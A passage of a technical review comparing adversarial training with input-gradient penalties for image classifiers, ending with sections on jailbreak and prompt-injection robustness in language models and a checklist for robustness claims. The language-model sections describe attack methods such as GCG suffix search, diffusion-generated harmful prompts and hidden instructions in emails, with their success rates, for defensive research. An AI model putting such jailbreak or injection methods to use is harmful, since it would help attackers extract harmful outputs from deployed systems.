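Under AutoAttack, the penalized networks matched three-step PGD training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. Adversarial training did better beyond those sizes, which Johnson and Rim attribute to larger perturbations leaving the region in which the network is linear. They don't claim that the same range of radii would hold for larger images, and MNIST is too easy a dataset to suggest that it would. The result shows that one can get the relevant local information without differentiating with respect to the input.

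### Smooth activations

Gradient penalties can fail badly on ReLU networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* isolates the effect of the activation function by replacing every ReLU in a clean-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which resemble ReLU but are smooth near zero. After three epochs of fine-tuning to recover clean accuracy, each version was trained for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty or three-step PGD. The table gives ImageNet accuracies, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

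| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that a ReLU network's input gradient jumps at the kinks, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

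The earlier ReLU neuron shows a problem with the penalty if we make its threshold b trainable, so that f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − b). The penalty never pushes b away from a training input, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty only by making the neuron less steep.

If we replace the ReLU with the smooth function (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αz)), with α = 20, the neuron has a nonzero slope even below the threshold. At x = 0.95 and b = 1, just below the threshold, its slope is 0.54, while a ReLU's would be zero, so the nearby bend affects the penalty. The derivative of that slope with respect to b is −7.9, so training raises the threshold, moving it away from the input.

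Adversarial training doesn't need the smooth activation because it uses the loss at the perturbed input. If the attack finds x = 1.05, the loss there is 2 · (1.05 − b), and its derivative with respect to b is −2, even for a ReLU. This difference may also explain why the penalized ReLU network lost so much clean accuracy. If the penalty had only missed the kinks, the network could have kept its clean accuracy and had little robustness. It lost both, as we would expect if the network could reduce the penalty only by becoming flatter.

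The optimizer also matters. Even on smooth networks, once the penalty was strong enough to compete with adversarial training, accuracy collapsed if the optimizer was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. Some earlier gradient penalties may therefore have failed because of poor optimization. Gradient penalties can also work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used it and gained substantial robustness, perhaps helped by their finite-difference estimate and weaker penalties.

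Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) studied how sharply an activation should bend in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks with three families of activations whose largest second derivative they could set exactly. The function in the neuron example belongs to one of these families, and its largest second derivative is α/4, or 5 for α = 20. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two residual networks and three versions of adversarial training, although each setting had only one training run. The largest second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, so by this measure both bend too gently.

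Yu and colleagues argue that gentler activations limit what a network can express, and that sharper ones increase the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, which tends to hurt robust accuracy on new data. The first claim seems too strong. In all three families, changing α is the same as multiplying the activation's input by α and dividing its output by α. The weights on either side could undo this, so a network can usually represent the same functions at any α. The effect more likely comes from training, for example through the initial weights or weight decay.

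Their experiments used adversarial training, so they don't establish how sharply the activation should bend for a gradient penalty. The best sharpness may well differ between the two methods, because a very sharp activation behaves like a ReLU, which works with adversarial training but apparently not with the penalty.

### When one-step training collapses

A penalty on the input gradient does worse than adversarial training. But one-step adversarial training can fail completely through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few parameter updates while accuracy under the one-step attack remains high. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies from Lin for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with the training radius equal to the attack radius.

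| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start | 43.2% | 0% | 0% | 11.0 |
| One step, larger random noise | 44.4% | 30.3% | 19.1% | 11.0 |
| One step, gradient-alignment penalty | 44.8% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 36.1 |
| One step, larger noise and Lin's penalty | 44.8% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 11.2 |
| Two PGD steps | 43.0% | 28.6% | 18.5% | 16.4 |
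| Ten PGD steps | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 59.1 |

The gradient-alignment penalty discourages the input gradient from changing direction between the original image and a randomly perturbed copy. At a perturbation size of 12/255, it raises robustness from zero to 30%. But larger random noise works about as well and needs no extra computation, so a penalty isn't the only way to get this improvement.

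One-step training and a gradient penalty agree to first order, which makes the collapse surprising, but they fail in opposite ways when the loss is not linear. Suppose the loss rises by gt(1 − t/ε) at distance t along the attack direction, with gε = 4. The loss rises by 1 halfway through the ball but is back at its original value at the edge, where the one-step example lies. One-step training therefore adds nothing to this network's loss, while a gradient penalty would add 4. The gradient penalty is zero when the loss is flat at the image, even if it is steep farther out. Multi-step PGD usually detects both problems because it recomputes the gradient as it moves.

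Lin found that, as in the example, the one-step attack lowered the loss on some training images instead of raising it. In a run at 16/255, the number of such images increased 19-fold in the epoch when training collapsed, and robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 updates. Lin's penalty targets these images directly and adds only 0.2 seconds per epoch.

A penalty that doesn't target the nonlinearity may be useless. When Lin added the TRADES penalty, with a weight of 6, to one-step training from a random start, accuracy under PGD was 11.3% at 8/255 and 0.03% at 12/255. The penalty also needs a search for the worst perturbation, which took only one step here, so the network could learn to make that search fail too.

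Larger networks can collapse sooner. A 34-layer wide residual network trained with one step from a random start had 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, where the smaller network had not collapsed. Swin-B also collapsed on ImageNet in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. At epoch 57 of one-step training, it had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack but 9.8% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty completed all 100 epochs without collapsing, and it was already 0.8 points ahead under ten-step PGD just before the one-step network collapsed.

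### What a decisive comparison would need

A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting checkpoint, data, architecture and amount of computation. The gradient penalty uses five passes per batch, between the four of one-step PGD and the six of two-step PGD. It would therefore need to be compared with two-step PGD and with one-step training protected against collapse, not only with three-step PGD. Alternatively, the penalty could train for 160 epochs to match the computation of 100 epochs of three-step PGD. Both methods would need early stopping on held-out images, because robust overfitting could otherwise put whichever one trained longer at a disadvantage.

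Each method would also need tuning at every test radius, for instance 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Varying the training radius in adversarial training and the weight of the penalty would give each method a curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Comparing the curves at the same clean accuracy would avoid the ambiguity in the CIFAR-10 result, where the two networks differed by 8 points on clean images. The experiment should measure all robust accuracies with AutoAttack and include both ReLU and smooth activations.

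Each setting needs several runs because some of the gaps are small. On CIFAR-10, Lin's standard deviation for ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 0.54 points over three runs. If ImageNet runs vary by a similar amount, the gap of 0.42 points at 1/255 could be due to chance.

If adversarial training is a first-order gradient penalty plus a remainder, the gap between the two methods for smooth networks should vanish as the radius shrinks, even when adversarial training uses that small radius. The gap should reappear at larger radii and narrow when the penalty also accounts for curvature inside the ball. A gap at radius 1/255 that remained after tuning and repeated runs would be harder to explain, because the two objectives are nearly the same there and any difference would have to come from how gradient descent minimizes them.

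## What the framing changes when choosing defenses and reading results

People who call adversarial training "just regularization" often conclude that a penalty that takes less compute can replace the attack, that small gradients show a network is robust, that the resulting smoothness protects against any small perturbation, and that higher robust accuracy means a better regularizer. Each of these conclusions holds in fewer cases than the phrase suggests.

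### Replacing the attack with a penalty

A penalty on the input gradient can reasonably replace the attack if the perturbation radius is small, the network has smooth activations and the optimizer is adaptive. Under these conditions, the penalty came within about a point of three-step adversarial training on ImageNet at radii up to 2/255, but not at 4/255. At 8/255 on small images, PGD training with a good recipe is better. Strong gradient penalties also work poorly with ReLU networks.

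The case for the penalty also depends on the compute budget. If the budget allows two-step PGD, switching to the penalty would save only about a sixth of the computation and lose the attack's information about the rest of the perturbation ball.

Language models face a similar trade-off. Penalties on the gradient or Jacobian with respect to word embeddings usually take less computation than adversarial training but can protect less against targeted attacks, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

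### Small gradients and small Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant can prove that a classifier is robust only when it is compared with the margin. If a perturbation of size one changes the margin by at most L, no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by L can change the label. Neither L nor the size of the input gradient proves robustness on its own, because rescaling the class scores changes both without changing any prediction.

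The table shows one input to a linear classifier with two classes and logistic loss, before and after rescaling the scores.

| Class scores | Margin | Lipschitz constant of the margin | Size of the input gradient | Distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.5 | 10 | 3.78 | 0.05 |
| Divided by 20 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Multiplied by 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

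An attack of radius 0.1 changes the label in all three rows. Dividing the scores makes the network's output less sensitive in absolute terms, but the margin shrinks by the same factor. Multiplying them reduces the loss gradient about 400-fold because the classifier becomes so confident that the loss is nearly flat at this input. Multiplying the scores also lowers the clean loss, so training can reduce both parts of a gradient-penalized objective this way on every example the network already classifies correctly.

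A saturated loss can also disable the attack. When the margin exceeds about 104, the probability of the wrong class rounds to zero in single precision. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD started at that input doesn't move. One of the attacks in AutoAttack avoids this problem by maximizing a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

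Several defenses from 2018 penalized the class scores, or logits, directly. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed penalizing the difference between the scores for an image and for its adversarial version, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also tried clean logit pairing, which penalizes the difference between the scores for two unperturbed images, and found it competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Logit squeezing penalizes the size of the scores. The last two methods need no attack during training, so their success would have been strong evidence that a penalty that takes little compute is enough for robustness.

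In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with these penalties and attacked them with PGD, first with common settings and then with more and larger steps and more random starting points. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images at a max-norm radius of 0.3.

| Training on MNIST | Clean | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
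|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The penalties had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Plots of the loss around an image showed many local maxima, where PGD stops climbing. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. An attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone didn't expose the problem either, since it left the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy.

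Adversarial logit pairing did better, perhaps because it includes a search for the worst perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, a network trained on clean images with this penalty kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for ordinary adversarial training. But on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. On the same dataset, adding the penalty to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who reduced the accuracy of a released ImageNet network to 0.6%.

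### Masking in TRADES

The second term of TRADES also compares the predictions at a clean input and a perturbed one, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that it sometimes has the same weakness. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack. Someone choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have picked the network with about half the AutoAttack accuracy of the other.

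Li and colleagues found masking more often with a weak penalty than with a strong one. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, and they trained ten networks for each setting. With a penalty weight of 1, all ten were masked at every batch size and learning rate tested. With a weight of 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven were masked. With a weight of 6, at most one run in ten was. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to test TRADES at weights of 0.1 and 1 on CIFAR-10, where masking is less common. Their figures may be accurate, but PGD alone can't confirm it.

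During training, masking appeared as a sudden drop in the gap between clean and adversarial training accuracy. In some epochs, the network even classified the perturbed images more accurately than the originals. Li and colleagues also tracked whether the attack had converged, using the first-order stationary condition. For a max-norm ball of radius ε, a perturbation δ found by the attack, and the gradient g of the loss at the perturbed input, it equals

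ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ

This is how much more the loss could rise, to first order, if the attack moved to the best point in the ball. A large value means that PGD stopped before converging. But the value is also zero when g is zero, so the test can't detect masking by a saturated loss. A complete check needs attacks that don't depend on the gradient of the training loss.

### Robustness in another norm

If adversarial training made a network smooth in general, robustness to max-norm perturbations would carry over to Euclidean ones. A network that resists every max-norm perturbation of size 8/255 does resist every Euclidean perturbation of length 8/255, because no coordinate of a vector can exceed the vector's length. But a common Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 128/255, 16 times as large. In the other direction, resisting every Euclidean perturbation of length 128/255 guarantees resistance to max-norm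 perturbations of only about 2.3/255 on images with 3,072 input values.

The dual norm explains what happens beyond these guarantees. To first order, max-norm training penalizes the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient, and Euclidean training penalizes its length. Suppose two gradients each have absolute entries that sum to 10. The first spreads this evenly over all 3,072 inputs and has length 0.18. The second puts 2.5 on each of four inputs and has length 5. A max-norm attack of size 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.31 in both cases, but a Euclidean attack of length 0.5 raises it by 0.09 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

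Max-norm training doesn't distinguish between these two gradients. Its penalty may even favor the more vulnerable kind, since penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to produce vectors with only a few large entries, as in the Lasso.

The choice of attack norm can also reverse a comparison between defenses. Finlay and Oberman's stronger gradient penalty did better than max-norm adversarial training under Euclidean attacks but worse under max-norm attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalist++* that improving max-norm robustness usually reduces Euclidean robustness, and earlier work found that robustness drops sharply when the training and test norms differ.

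Averages over several attacks can hide the conflict. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness over several norms for leading CIFAR-10 models. The exact figure needs confirmation because it comes from a single-author synthesis and software paper, but the direction of the gap agrees with the geometry.

### Other causes of a higher robust accuracy

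A defense that adds a new penalty can have higher robust accuracy for reasons other than the penalty. TRADES, the best-known example, reached 56.6%, almost ten points above the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But TRADES had relied on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues also stopped ordinary PGD training at its best checkpoint, it reached 56.8%. In their reproduction, the two methods were within a point of each other both at the best checkpoint (55.9% for TRADES, 56.8% for PGD training) and at the end of training (49.4% and 48.6%).

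Weight decay can affect results about as much as a new defense does. Ghiasi and colleagues gained almost five points on CIFAR-10 by changing only how they applied it. For comparison, Rice and colleagues lowered their best robust error by more than six points by adding images. If a paper reports a two-point gain over a baseline with default weight decay, the gain may therefore come from a better weight decay setting.

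Weight averaging is harder to notice because it can be part of the method. *Generalist++* trains separate networks for tasks such as classifying clean images and resisting max-norm attacks, and periodically combines their parameters. The final network is also a running average, which keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each step and adds 0.1% of the current mixture. To test whether separating the tasks helps, the baseline should be an ordinary adversarially trained network with the same weight averaging. Otherwise the gain could come from the averaging alone.

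The attack used for testing matters as much as the baseline. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, the module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 49.1% to 58.7%. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 3.0 points, from 44.3% to 47.3%. Two older modules in the same comparison raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack.

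To isolate the effect of a penalty, one should compare the method with a baseline whose penalty weight is zero, and tune the baseline's weight decay and learning rate with as many trials as the method received. Both should otherwise use the same setup, including the data, averaging and early stopping on held-out images. Repeating the comparison without averaging or extra data shows whether the penalty still helps. The effects of the penalty, averaging and extra data can overlap, so their separate gains need not add up.

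### Language models and embedding space

The gap between a mathematical perturbation and a real attack is much wider for language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first layer turns each token into a vector called an embedding. An attacker who wants to jailbreak the model, or get harmful answers it would normally refuse, can usually change only the text. Searching over text is slow because the attacker can't take a small step from one token toward another.

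Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by perturbing the embeddings with PGD. The attack moves each token's embedding by a Euclidean distance of up to ε to make a given harmful answer as likely as possible. Training then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely at the perturbed embeddings, while a second loss on ordinary prompts is meant to keep the model useful.

Attackers send text, not perturbed embeddings. If the nearest other token is 1 away and ε is 0.05, the ball contains no other text, so the worst-case loss over the ball doesn't bound the loss for any token substitution. An attack that appends tokens always falls outside the ball. Most points in the ball also don't correspond to any text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing adversarial embeddings with their nearest real tokens consistently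 made the attack fail, because the replacement moved the embeddings too far.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyze why training on such points might still help. They study a linear transformer, a simplified language model without the usual nonlinearities, which reads examples of a linear regression problem in its prompt and predicts the answer for a new input. They bound the adversarial loss by a surrogate with four terms: a multiple of the clean squared error, two penalties proportional to ε², and one proportional to ε⁴. The penalties depend on both the parameters and the data distribution.

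Minimizing the surrogate gives a formula close to ridge regression. Ridge regression adds α to the diagonal of a matrix before inverting it, and this solution adds ε² times the total variance of the inputs instead. So in this model, embedding-space adversarial training acts like a data-dependent ridge penalty. But this result is for the surrogate, which is four times the clean loss even at ε = 0, so it weights the clean error and the penalties differently from the original objective.

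Fu and Wang also prove an upper bound on the error when an attacker perturbs the last examples in the prompt, which represent a jailbreak suffix. The first part of the bound shrinks as ε grows, but a constant remains, so the theorem doesn't show that the error keeps falling. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix and gets worse when the largest ones grow. One reason to expect this is that training can enlarge the embeddings and shrink the attention weights to match, so that a perturbation of fixed size matters less, as can happen in kernel methods with learned features.

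Based on this theory, they added a penalty on the spread of these singular values to continuous adversarial training and tested it on six language models. For three of them, the table shows the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a suffix of tokens, and the win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions.

| Model | GCG success: original | GCG success: continuous training | GCG success: with added penalty | Win rate: original | Win rate: continuous training | Win rate: with added penalty |
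|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

Continuous training clearly reduced GCG's success, but often made models much less useful. The effect of the added penalty is less clear. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial loss by 0.5 without the penalty and by 0.1 with it, so the better win rate on Vicuna may come from the weaker adversarial loss. A run with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show whether it does. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on attack success.

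In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found that robustness inside the ball did not carry over to other prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write natural-sounding prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful answer. They then tested versions of Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors.

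| Training of Llama3-8B | GCG success | Success of generated prompts | Success of the best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous training on a fixed set of prompts | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with continuous training | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure of continuous training to the small set of prompts around which it searches. Their ablation supports this, since adding generated prompts cut the best attack's success rate from 88% to 36%. The perturbations also matter, because without perturbations, random variations of the prompt, such as changes in capitalization, still succeeded 88% of the time. Training therefore needs both a good sample of prompts and a search around each one, and a smoothness penalty at a few training prompts provides only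 part of this.

In the same experiment, Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. This makes the training hard to describe as a penalty of strength ε, because the first-order formula has no usable value of ε and the effective strength depends on the attack's optimizer.

*MixAT* (2025) combines continuous perturbations with attacks on real text, and concludes that using only one kind limits how well robustness generalizes. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the generated prompts still succeeded 77% of the time against this mixture, which suggests that the variety of the text matters as well as its form.

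Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found no gain from continuous training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads. They inserted ten trainable embeddings into each hidden instruction, optimized them for five or ten steps, and tried three positions. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time across the six versions, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. With ten steps and the embeddings placed between sentences, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell to 25.9%, from 46.5% before any defense. These are small trials on one model, and the benchmark probably used fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier defense kept the success rate of fixed attacks below 10% but failed more than 95% of the time when attackers adapted to it.

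The usual training loss implicitly acts as a regularizer that works against robustness, because it keeps the new model close to the undefended one on attacked inputs, where the undefended one follows the attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues instead keep the new model close to the undefended model's behavior on the same input without the injection. This resembles TRADES, which also pulls the prediction under attack toward the clean prediction. In Chen and colleagues' main result, when both versions also used adversarial training on text, this change alone cut attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 across three adaptive attacks, compared with the usual loss, so the target of a penalty can matter more than its strength.

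### A checklist for robustness claims

These checks apply to a research paper or to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

- State the attack, norm, radius and search budget. For a language model, say whether the attackers could see the defense's responses and adapt to them.
- Report AutoAttack for image classifiers, then increase PGD's steps, step size and number of starting points until accuracy stops falling. Accuracy that rises under a weaker attack but not under a stronger one doesn't count as a gain.
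- Look for masking. Warning signs include an attack without gradients that beats PGD, higher accuracy on perturbed inputs than on clean ones, and accuracy that stays above chance at very large radii.
- Train several networks with different random seeds and report all of them.
- Give the baseline the same architecture, data, early stopping and weight averaging, and tune its weight decay as carefully as that of the new method.
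- Remove each added term in turn without changing the weights of the others.
- Compare methods at the same clean accuracy, or at the same usefulness on ordinary prompts.
- Test perturbations that training didn't cover, such as another norm or naturally worded prompts, and report the worst result as well as the average.
- If the paper calls the method regularization, say what the penalty depends on and whether it equals the adversarial loss, bounds it, or approximates it at small radii.
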